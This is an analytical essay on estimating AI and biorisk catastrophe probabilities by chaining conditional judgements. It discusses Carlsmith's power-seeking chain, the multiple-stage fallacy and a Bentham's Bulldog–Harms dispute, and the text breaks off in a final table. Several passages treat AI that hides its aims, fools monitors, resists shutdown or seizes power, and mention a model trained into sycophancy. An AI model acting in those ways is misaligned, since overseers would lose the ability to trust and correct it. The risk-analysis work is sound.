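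The critic has the stronger argument about the size of the total, because a model that holds defences fixed while attackers improve will miss some of the largest effects, however well experts judge each step. SaferAI's approach is more useful for finding out which steps matter. The modeller defended it by citing research from the 1980s and 1990s, including the experiment described earlier in which business students answered general-knowledge questions. Answering such questions is very different from forecasting cybercrime. A better test would be to ask similar groups of experts both kinds of question. A large difference between the answers would show that something was wrong with the chain or with the experts' totals, even before anyone knew the true figure. The modeller said that SaferAI hoped to do this and to use the totals to correct the chain, but had so far lacked the time and money.

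### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has asked experts for overall probabilities. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They then revised their estimates under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

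| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do so, but two safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

One of the two safeguards required the most capable models to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks. The other was a requirement in major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders.

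The last row gives the risk with both safeguards in place, so it doesn't show how often one fails when the other has failed. Taken at face value, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards reduce that increase to 0.1 points, or about a tenth. This could happen if each safeguard stopped about two-thirds of the danger that reached it, or if protection against jailbreaks stopped 80% and screening stopped only about half of what remained. An AI company deciding how much it can rely on screening would need to know which is the case.

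Even the figure of a tenth is doubtful. Screening would also stop some people who never used AI, so part of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may be a reduction in the original 0.3%. Subtracting one median from another also may not give the median expert's view of the difference. It would be more informative to ask experts directly how many of 100 people who got usable instructions from an AI despite its safeguards could also get the DNA they needed past screening.

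Luca Righetti, who also worked on the institute's study, estimated the risk from a single route, an attack by one person acting alone. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) puts the annual probability of an epidemic caused this way at 0.15%. This would rise to 1.0% if AI helped science and engineering graduates plan an attack and also raised by ten percentage points the share of them who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered without seeing Righetti's estimate.

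Most participants in the institute's study expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, and had not risen towards 1.5%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the participants were different and the later one also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Some participants may also not have known about the test result. Still, the surveys suggest that experts' answers about a hypothetical AI may be a poor guide to what experts will think once that AI exists. Imagining a new ability may make its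 dangers more vivid than hearing that a model has passed a test.

The later survey also asked for predictions about a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16%. Survey participants overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, whereas those in the earlier study had underestimated how soon it would do well on a virology test.

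When 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts of what novices could do fell by much more. This difference is reasonable if they thought most of the risk came from accidents or from skilled people, whom the trial did not test.

### Putting numbers on safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some researchers have proposed giving each claim in the argument a probability and combining the probabilities into a level of confidence in the conclusion. Murray and colleagues describe a framework that produces a single estimate of the remaining risk by combining evidence about threats with evidence about safeguards on a model that customers reach over the internet. They also report that, with these methods, high confidence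 in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in each claim, and that simple ways of combining claims often assume, without good reason, that the claims are independent.

Suppose the conclusion depends on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, there is only a 60% chance that all ten are true. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each claim. But if all the doubts came from a single source, such as a testing method that might not work, the ten claims would be true or false together, and the conclusion would be 95% likely. Assuming independence would then make the system look less safe than it is.

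The error goes the other way when a safety case gives alternative reasons for the same conclusion. A developer might argue that a model refuses dangerous requests and that monitoring would catch any answer it did give. These two reasons form a chain of safeguards, and if they share a cause of failure, assuming independence makes the system look safer than it is. A single safety case can include both kinds of argument, so multiplying probabilities throughout could make some parts look too weak and others too strong.

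### A narrow estimate of losing control

A model from June 2026 uses a chain of barriers to estimate the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its median is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The model lists six threats, gives each a most likely probability of between 10% and 20%, and places two or three barriers in the way. One threat is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims. The barriers against it are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring its internal workings, and other alignment techniques. The probability of losing control in this way is

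0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

where the last three numbers are the barriers' failure probabilities. Adding up the six threats gives about 12.4%, and the simulation gives slightly more because some of the input ranges are lopsided.

The modellers took these inputs from published reports and surveys, often by inference. For example, they estimated that efforts to contain an AI would fail 60% of the time, based partly on role-playing experiments in which a person playing an AI tries to talk a guard into releasing it. They usually set the limits for a barrier ten percentage points above and below the most likely value.

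The model also gives an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a ten-point scale for loss of control. This figure is low mainly because the formula multiplies severity by the probability of losing control, which is only 12.8% in the model. The modellers take it as a sign that measures to limit the damage would usually work if control were lost, but it is a poor guide to how bad the outcome would be. Dividing it by 12.8% gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds together the severities of six different consequences.

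The 90% interval is much too narrow. The simulation draws 23 inputs independently in each run, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. But someone who is too optimistic about one alignment technique is probably too optimistic about the rest. If all the inputs moved up and down together within the modellers' own ranges, the 90% interval would run from about 6% to 24%. In the modellers' sensitivity analysis, moving only the probabilities of the six threats to the ends of their ranges gives 8.2% and 17.9%, both well outside the published interval. SaferAI's simulation also draws each factor separately, but it uses one expert's estimates at a time, which at least preserves the disagreement between experts.

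Shared causes affect the median too. An AI that can fool its developers during training may also be able to fool the people monitoring it, so the barriers against deception are unlikely to fail independently. If the barriers against each threat overlapped completely, anything that got past the most reliable one would get past them all, and the total would be about 38%. An overlap halfway between that and independence would give about 25%.

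Dependence between the threats has the opposite effect. The model adds their probabilities as though no two could happen together. But the same AI might both deceive its developers and resist being switched off, and the model would count that loss of control twice. A credible interval would have to allow for both kinds of dependence and the uncertainty in the inputs, and would probably be several times as wide as the published one.

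## What have chained estimates of AI catastrophe produced?

Several people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by splitting it into steps, judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. Their estimates range from less than one in a million to more than three in four. They disagree mostly about a few steps, mainly whether developers can make AI safe and whether people could regain control after a serious failure.

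### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely people are to lose power permanently to AI systems by 2070. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

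| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
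| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explicitly bases some of his estimates on the earlier steps. He raises the fourth probability "a lot" because the second and third steps describe a world where dangerous systems are tempting to use. He goes no higher than 65% partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and provoke a response. He also admits that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier steps being true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are.

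As a partial check, he merged the six steps into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, though he already knew the answer he was trying to match. Using low and high values in the six-step version gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to over 10%, without saying which steps had changed.

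### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers published their own probabilities for Carlsmith's argument. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A forecasting company later asked a group of superforecasters about the same steps. They answered separately, debated the questions as a team and updated their answers in May 2023. The reviewers' column below leaves out one reviewer who merged several steps. For the last step, it also leaves out another who may have misread it.

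| Step | Carlsmith | Lowest and highest reviewer | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |

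The lowest overall estimate, 0.00002%, is so low almost entirely because of two answers. The reviewer gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that humanity would lose power. Replacing both answers with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the reviewer's overall estimate to 0.7%.

Modest differences on each question can also multiply into a large difference overall. One reviewer's answers multiply to 0.4% and another's to 44%, more than a hundred times as much, yet they differ on any one question by at most a factor of five, on how hard it is to build safe systems. They differ by a factor of about three on humanity losing power, and by a factor of 2.6 on whether the systems become possible by 2070. The second reviewer gave an overall probability of 65%, higher than the 44% product of the six answers.

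The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. Multiplying their medians for the first four steps gives a 10% chance that power-seeking AI causes over $1 trillion of damage, not far below his 14%. For humanity losing power, their figure is 0.5% and his is 5.4%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would recover from such a disaster.

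The last step widens the gap, but it is a poor test of forecasting skill because whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe depends on what a person values as well as on what the AI does.

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole question was 1%. The two figures need not match, because the median forecaster may differ from step to step. Still, a fivefold gap is large, and quoting only one figure hides it.

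### Bates and the spread of opinion

Carlsmith's reviewers could differ tenfold on a single step, and a chain built from one best guess per step ignores that uncertainty. Alex Bates, a health economist, tried to include it in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The respondents assumed that someone had already invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

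The six questions were close to Carlsmith's, but they assumed that AGI would be invented, so Bates dropped the first step and added one requiring that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic. The average answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. The average was 23.2% when the survey asked for the overall probability directly, but the essay's headline figure is 1.6%.

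That figure comes from a simulation adapted from a 2018 paper on why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. Each of the 5,000 runs picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the six answers together. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around one in 20 gave 50% or more.

An invented example shows why most runs come out low. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, so the average is 60%. Multiplying the averages gives 4.7%. If a simulation draws each step separately, the mean of its results is also 4.7%, but a typical run has three high draws and three low ones:

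0.9³ × 0.3³ = 0.02

About two runs in three give 2% or less. A few runs with five or six high draws give between 18% and 53%, which pulls the mean up. One low draw cuts the product to a third of what a high draw would have given, and later draws can't raise it again because multiplying by a probability never increases a number.

Wide uncertainty about each step therefore lowers the typical result but does not change the mean, provided the draws are independent. The mean of Bates's runs was about 9.6%. The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results much more influence than the ordinary mean does.

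The mean is the right average for the chance that the event will happen. Suppose half of 1,000 factories each have a 0.1% chance of an accident this year and the other half each have a 50% chance. An insurer should expect about 250 accidents. The geometric mean of the odds implies a probability of 3%, or about 30 accidents. Most of the simulated runs mix answers from several people, so they are not forecasts that anyone made. This weakens the best argument for using a geometric average here, which is that such averages have done well in tests of combining several people's forecasts of one event.

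Drawing a new respondent for every question also lowers the mean if each person's answers tend to be high or low together, as with Experts C and D. In the invented example, suppose it is equally likely that all six steps have a probability of 90% or that all six have 30%. The mean is then (0.53 + 0.0007) / 2, or about 27%, nearly six times the 4.7% from independent draws.

The survey shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Some people skipped questions, so the comparison is not exact.

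| How the answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| A new respondent for each question | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing answers from different respondents nearly halves the mean, but the choice of average makes a much bigger difference. Bates accepted that the method is fragile if the answers are correlated, but judged the correlations in the survey too small to overturn the conclusion. That is reasonable for the claim that many combinations of answers give a low risk, but it does not make 1.6% a sensible probability of catastrophe.

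Bates also looked for the question that best separates high-risk runs from low-risk ones, and recommended research on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to seize power. The self-described experts put the chance of such an AI disempowering humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, and the two groups differed much less on the other questions. The superforecasters also disagreed most sharply with Carlsmith over this step.

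### A ten-step chain for the arrival of AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain for an earlier question, whether transformative AI will arrive by 2043. The paper defines this as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human. Its ten steps cover software, hardware, and social and political obstacles, and the probability of each step assumes the earlier ones have succeeded. The probabilities range from 16% to 95%, and their product is 0.4%.

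In a chain of ten steps, moderate doubt at each step is enough to produce an estimate as low as 0.4%. Ten steps at 58% each would give that same figure, while ten at 90% would give 35%.

AI has improved greatly since 2023, which most directly raises the odds of the software steps. This progress doesn't refute the forecast, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not count superhuman AI that is expensive to run, or cheap AI with uneven abilities, as meeting it. They could accept most of the progress so far and still expect hardware, costs or politics to keep the rest from happening by 2043.

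But progress on one step should also change the probabilities of the others. If the least likely step, at 16%, became certain and nothing else changed, the product would rise only to 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that the deadline limits many of the steps, so lack of time is a shared cause of failure. If the software arrives years early, engineers have more years to make it cheap and build enough chips. Someone updating the chain in 2026 should therefore revise the probabilities of the remaining steps as well as crossing off those that have happened.

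### Five protections that would all have to fail

The chained estimate most like a series of safeguards comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could prevent this and estimated the chance that each works if the earlier ones have failed.

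Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a reply that states the conditions more fully, and the blogger accepted his wording as accurate. The table uses his version.

| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance that all have failed so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI never becomes able to seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes nearly all powerful AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
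| Researchers find other methods, and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch AI behaving dangerously, shut it down and ban it until it is safe | 60% | 3.2% |
| Even advanced AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Multiplying the failure probabilities gives

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026

The estimate has no deadline, since the blogger told Harms that the first row meant any time until the very distant future. In the last row, the blogger originally put the chance that AI would be able to defeat humanity at 70%, which would have made the total 2.3%. He raised that chance to 80% after learning that a trained AI could probably run on a personal computer.

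The 2.6% covers only AI that acts against its developers' wishes. He puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so his total for AI is closer to 10%. He calls even 2.6% an insane risk for humanity to take.

The first and last rows hardly lower the total. Without the three rows in the middle, the chain would give 72%. If each of those three had an even chance of failing, the chain would give 9%, so most of the blogger's optimism comes from them.

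His case for the second row is that training rewards AI for behaving well and can punish attempts to seize power especially heavily, and he thinks today's models show that this works. Harms answers that these models look friendly only because they are too weak to do much harm. He adds that training on human approval teaches an AI to say what people want to hear, and mentions OpenAI's GPT-4o, which such training had made sycophantic. Since both expect weak models to look harmless, the good behaviour of current models does little to settle the dispute.

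For the third row, the blogger expects researchers to test AI repeatedly in controlled settings, inspect its internal workings, and get help from models that aren't yet dangerous. For the fourth, he thinks an AI is very unlikely to go straight from harmless to able to take over the world. He expects at least one failure worse than the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and thinks governments would respond by banning the technology.

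These three protections could easily fail together, because an AI that hid its aims well could behave perfectly in training, pass the researchers' tests, and avoid any early mistake that would alarm governments. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the blogger's figures already allow for the earlier failures.

Suppose they don't, and 30%, 30% and 40% are the ordinary failure probabilities of the middle three protections. Suppose also that advanced AI has a 25% chance of being able to hide its aims, and that each of the three fails 90% of the time if it can. To match the ordinary figures, they must fail 10%, 10% and 23% of the time when AI can't hide its aims. The probability that all three fail together would be 0.18, compared with 0.036 if their failures were independent. The whole chain would then give 13%, five times the blogger's answer.

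Someone with those beliefs should give researchers' methods a 70% chance of failing if ordinary training has failed, and a shutdown an 88% chance of failing if both have failed. The blogger gave 30% and 40%, and says he explicitly assumed the earlier failures. If he did, he must think either that the protections share few causes of failure or that each is considerably more reliable on its own than these figures suggest. Harms doubts that he allowed enough for the earlier failures.

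### Writing the dependences down

Another entry in the 2022 contest tried to solve this problem with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. Every event has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of its causes. Because an event can have several causes and affect several other events, the network can represent connections that an expert using a simple chain has to account for mentally.

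The entry gives a small example. There is a 30% chance that building AGI is feasible and a 60% chance that people have a strong incentive to build it. If it is feasible, developers succeed 90% of the time with the incentive and 5% of the time without it. The probability that they build it is

0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168

The incentive also affects whether anyone uses the AI. Suppose they do so 80% of the time with the incentive and 20% without it. An analyst who ignored the incentive's effect on whether developers build AGI would average these using the original 60% chance of the incentive, get a 56% chance of use, and conclude that someone builds and uses AGI with probability 0.094. But if developers have built AGI, there is a 96% chance that the incentive was present. The network automatically accounts for this, which raises the chance of use to the correct 78% and the joint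 probability to 0.131.

For the full problem, the network gave a probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI of 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. Assuming that someone builds AGI by 2070, those figures rise to 5.3% and 11.2%. The inputs were still judgements, many taken from earlier estimates, so making the dependences explicit did not by itself produce a high estimate. It also requires experts to estimate more probabilities. An event with four possible causes, each present or absent, needs 16 conditional probabilities, whereas a step in a chain needs one.

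In the June 2026 model described earlier, the chain for deceptive AI alone gives almost the same probability as the blogger's. The model's total of 12.8% is much higher mainly because it adds five more threats. Carlsmith's six steps follow one main route to catastrophe. He treated the product of their probabilities as a lower bound because AI could also seize power in other ways, which he thought might add a percentage point or two.

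## Does multiplying a chain of judgements make the risk look too small?

Carlsmith, Bentham's Bulldog, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders all multiplied a series of probabilities and got a small number. In March 2016 Yudkowsky argued that this method produces small numbers whatever the subject, and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by listing the stages an event has to pass through, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and concluding that the event is very unlikely. If Yudkowsky is right, multiplying experts' answers about each AI safeguard could make harm, the event at the end of the chain, look too unlikely.

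### Six stages at 50% each

Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages in Silver's forecast: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and six halves multiply to about 1.6%.

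By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 74%. Trump won it, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's later admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

Yudkowsky attributes results like this to three mistakes. First, people multiply unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones, or they condition on the earlier stages but adjust too little. Second, they treat every stage as necessary when the event could happen another way. Third, they avoid probabilities close to one, so each extra stage lowers the product, and a sceptic can get a low answer by adding stages. A chain can contain any one of these mistakes without the others.

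### Failing to condition far enough

Silver could have given Trump a 50% chance at every stage and still reached a much higher total. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump's support was solid, in which case he would pass each stage with probability 0.9, and that otherwise he would pass each with probability 0.4. The ordinary probability of passing any one stage is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. The probability of passing all six is

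0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11

or about seven times Silver's figure. By the time Trump has passed four stages, the probability that his support is solid has risen from 20% to 86%, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a forecaster could have thought Trump unlikely to win in 2015 and still agreed with the markets in March.

The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver. Traders in March knew that Trump had passed four stages, but they also knew how easily he had won and which rivals had dropped out. Someone forecasting in August had to allow for the chance that he would only just pass those stages. Part of the gap between 25% and 74% therefore comes from news that nobody could have had in advance. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast in 2015 might not have been crazy. He objects to the 50% for each of the last two stages,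 since Trump would reach them only if he had already done surprisingly well.

Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* also criticises the six-stage theory for misleading FiveThirtyEight, Silver's website. According to the piece, Trump's nomination was nearly inevitable by early February 2016. Even if Trump had passed three stages by then, a 50% chance of passing each of the other three would have given him only a 12.5% chance of the nomination.

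The chain rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the inputs, as the usual reply to Yudkowsky points out. But someone can know the rule and still misjudge the conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky suspects that people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. His second example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman split the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology could revive people frozen at death, into many steps. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that a footnote had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a person's brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.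 But he agreed that it is hard to take in a series of imagined successes, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post showed how much work full conditioning would take. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, a likely explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone would find a way to revive people. The reader thought that about nine in ten of the remaining failure probabilities should be lower. Kaufman would have had to look for explanations like this at each of around 30 probabilities, which is far more work than a chain of three safeguards requires.

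Experts can also fail to learn from other people's correct predictions. Suppose a developer expected both refusal training and the output filter to hold, and an outside critic predicted that both would fail. If both fail, the developer has a reason to take the critic's view of human review more seriously, even without understanding how the critic reached it. A developer who only asks what caused the two failures would miss this evidence.

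### Ignoring other routes

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain gives the probability that the event happens and every listed stage occurs on the way. It leaves out cases where the event happens without one of the stages. Arbital points out that Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that there was no convention fight in the sixth. One could call the sixth stage unnecessary, or say that its probability was almost 1 once Trump had passed the fifth. Either way, removing one of the six probabilities of one half doubles the total, from 1.6% to 3.1%.

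How much a chain misses in this way depends on the subject. Kaufman defended his chain by arguing that cryonics had only one serious route to success, which was to scan the brain and run it on a computer. He gave physical revival of the frozen body less than a 0.1% chance.

Carlsmith considered how AI could take power even if some of his six steps didn't happen. Developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or accidentally release systems that weren't attractive to use. He doubted that such cases made up more than half the risk, so including them would at most double his 5% estimate. Most of his later steps, such as AI causing great damage, are part of almost any AI takeover, so listing them excludes very little.

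### Avoiding probabilities near one

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and somebody divides it into 24 equally likely steps. Each step needs a conditional probability of 99.6% for the product to be 90%. An expert who gives each step 95%, thinking that sounds confident enough, will get 29%, so caution about each step makes the expert overconfident that the event won't happen.

Yudkowsky thinks this is especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. The markets' 74% for Trump roughly equalled a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of being nominated at the convention. A commentator who gave those two figures without a market to cite would have sounded rash.

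The suspicion that sceptics add stages on purpose is harder to test because it concerns motives. Kaufman said he had wanted cryonics to work and had set a threshold for signing up before he built the model. He did admit to a related mistake in his first version, which he later corrected. It had so many categories labelled "other" that unspecified problems alone had a 75% chance of preventing revival.

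Too much caution about likely steps can explain only part of Carlsmith's low total. His first two steps are that people will be able to build powerful AI by 2070 and that they will have strong incentives to do so. Progress since 2021 has made these two look the closest to certain, but raising both to 100% would only increase his total from 5% to about 10%. His most worried reviewer gave more than 77%, and most of that gap comes from real disagreement about the later steps.

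### The case for splitting the question anyway

Carlsmith replied to critics who raised the multiple-stage fallacy by arguing that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true. The experiments on conjunctions support him, since people who judge a combination of events as a whole tend to overestimate its probability. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that well-controlled experiments usually find people rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts no more than half the time. That is still a serious error, and multiplying prevents it because a product of probabilities can never be larger than its first factor.

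Carlsmith reworded his chain by merging its six steps into three, and also by asking what would have to go right. Rewording is a good test for under-updating and excessive caution, because the answer should not depend on the number of steps or on whether the question is about success or failure. The test is better if someone else answers the new version.

Carlsmith doubted that many critics would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them. He expected them to disagree with the premises themselves, and his reviewers' answers support this. One critic preferred the philosopher Nick Bostrom's method of examining a single argument from many sides until a flaw appears. That may be a better way to discover that an argument is wrong. Carlsmith had the more modest aim of letting people who already took the argument seriously see exactly where they disagreed.

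### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's chain

Bentham's Bulldog, who estimated a 2.6% chance that five protections against AI would all fail, knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. In a passage that Harms quotes, he agrees that enough stages and enough false modesty can make almost anything look improbable. But he says his chain differs from Silver's forecast, and each of his steps assumes the earlier failures. He argues that if Trump had passed three stages, he would very probably pass the others, whereas if ordinary training fails to make AI safe, other methods could still succeed.

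Harms replied in 2026 that intending to condition does not guarantee doing it, and argued that the chain contains all three mistakes. His best evidence is that the blogger gives some of the same reasons for optimism twice. In the second row of the chain, the blogger gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working, because developers can reward good behaviour in many settings. In the third row, the blogger assumes that this has failed and gives other methods a 70% chance of working, but the reasons listed include steering the AI with reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. If those reasons accounted for half of the third row's 70%, removing them would leave other methods a 35% chance of working and raise the total risk from 2.6% to 5.6%.

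In the comments on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader objected that Harms had criticised only training on human ratings, when the blogger meant current methods in general. Harms accepted the point. The broader reading makes the second row more plausible, because developers have better methods than human ratings alone, but it makes the third row less plausible, because more methods have already failed by the time it applies.

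Harms also objects to the blogger's remark that many steps are considerably uncertain if one takes "the outside view" of each, which roughly means judging it by general experience and ignoring its details. Harms imagines someone who asks, for each of the next hundred years, whether humanity will survive superintelligent AI that year, given that it has survived so far. The person knows nothing in particular about 2093, for example, so 99% seems reasonable. But a hundred such answers multiply to a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, and the person never considered whether that overall risk was plausible.

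Harms uses a chain of his own for the fourth row, which gives a 60% chance that people would shut down dangerous AI and ban it. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and keep the ban in place. If each condition has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. He borrowed the 80% and the arithmetic from the blogger's essay, but he criticises this kind of reasoning elsewhere in the reply. People who had just united to defeat a dangerous AI would probably be unusually willing to keep it banned, so 80% may be too low for the last condition. Replacing 60% with 33% would raise the blogger's total only to 4.4%.

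The number of rows doesn't show whether catastrophe or safety is more likely. Another reader argued that if catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, safety requires only one thing to go right, and that the two can't both be improbable. That is true of the five rows taken together, since any one of them going right would prevent the catastrophe. But a single row can depend on several things going right, as the shutdown does.

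Among other routes, Harms mentions deliberate misuse of AI, which the blogger counts separately, and people gradually losing influence as AI outcompetes them. He also suggests that one power-hungry AI could hold humanity hostage even if the vast majority of AIs were safe. The second row doesn't cover this case, because the wording the blogger accepted requires only a large majority of powerful AIs to be aligned with humanity.

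Harms would replace the five rows with two questions: whether people build superintelligent AI at all, and whether it turns out fine if they do. Merging rows wouldn't change the total if the original answers were right, but it would make the claims they imply easier to see. The blogger gives the middle three protections chances of working that look moderate, 70%, 70% and 60%, but together they imply a 96% chance that at least one works. His figures also imply a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if people do build AI able to seize power, and Harms thinks anyone below 5% on that question is overconfident or uninformed. Someone who would hesitate to give 96% or 2.9% as a direct answer has reason to recheck the separate rows.

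### Adding up too many alternatives

The reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy makes an event look too likely. Someone lists many routes to the event, gives each a small but noticeable probability, and adds them up. Twenty routes at 5% each add up to 100%. If the routes are independent, allowing for overlap lowers the chance that at least one happens to 64%. But if the true probability of each is 0.1%, that chance is only 2%.

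People rarely do this sum explicitly. They are more likely to say that there are many ways for something to happen and leave the listener thinking it must be probable. This makes the error harder to spot than one in a chain with its numbers written out.

The two errors are often the same error, because a chain of things that must all go right is also a list of things that could go wrong. Harms's imaginary forecaster therefore both underestimates survival and overestimates disaster. One critic of AI pessimism raised this problem in response to the argument that two dozen things will change once AI becomes more powerful than people, and that developers are unlikely to handle every one correctly at the first attempt. If the 24 problems are related, developers who solve some of them are more likely to solve the others, so multiplying 24 separate chances of success would exaggerate the danger.

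### The charge applied to safeguards

Whether multiplying makes the risk from a chain of safeguards look too small depends on which mistake the expert makes and on the true probabilities. In the rare-language example, an expert who moves only halfway from the ordinary failure probability of 0.26 to the correct conditional ones, 0.65 and 0.86, will say 0.46 and 0.56. The joint failure probability then comes out as

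0.26 × 0.46 × 0.56 = 0.067

which is less than half the correct 0.147. This is the error Yudkowsky describes.

Suppose three safeguards fail independently, each with a probability of 0.01. All three fail on one request in a million. An expert who is reluctant to go below 0.05 gives that figure for each safeguard, and the product is 0.000125, which is 125 times too high. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes the product too low when the true values are near one and too high when they are near zero. Yudkowsky's examples are of the first kind, since the event will probably pass each stage, but a harmful request will probably not get past a good safeguard, so the error there is in the other direction.

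Both errors can occur in the same chain. Suppose each safeguard ordinarily fails 1% of the time, but the second fails 30% of the time when the first has failed, and the third fails 60% of the time when the first two have.

| | First fails | Second then fails | Third then fails | All three fail |
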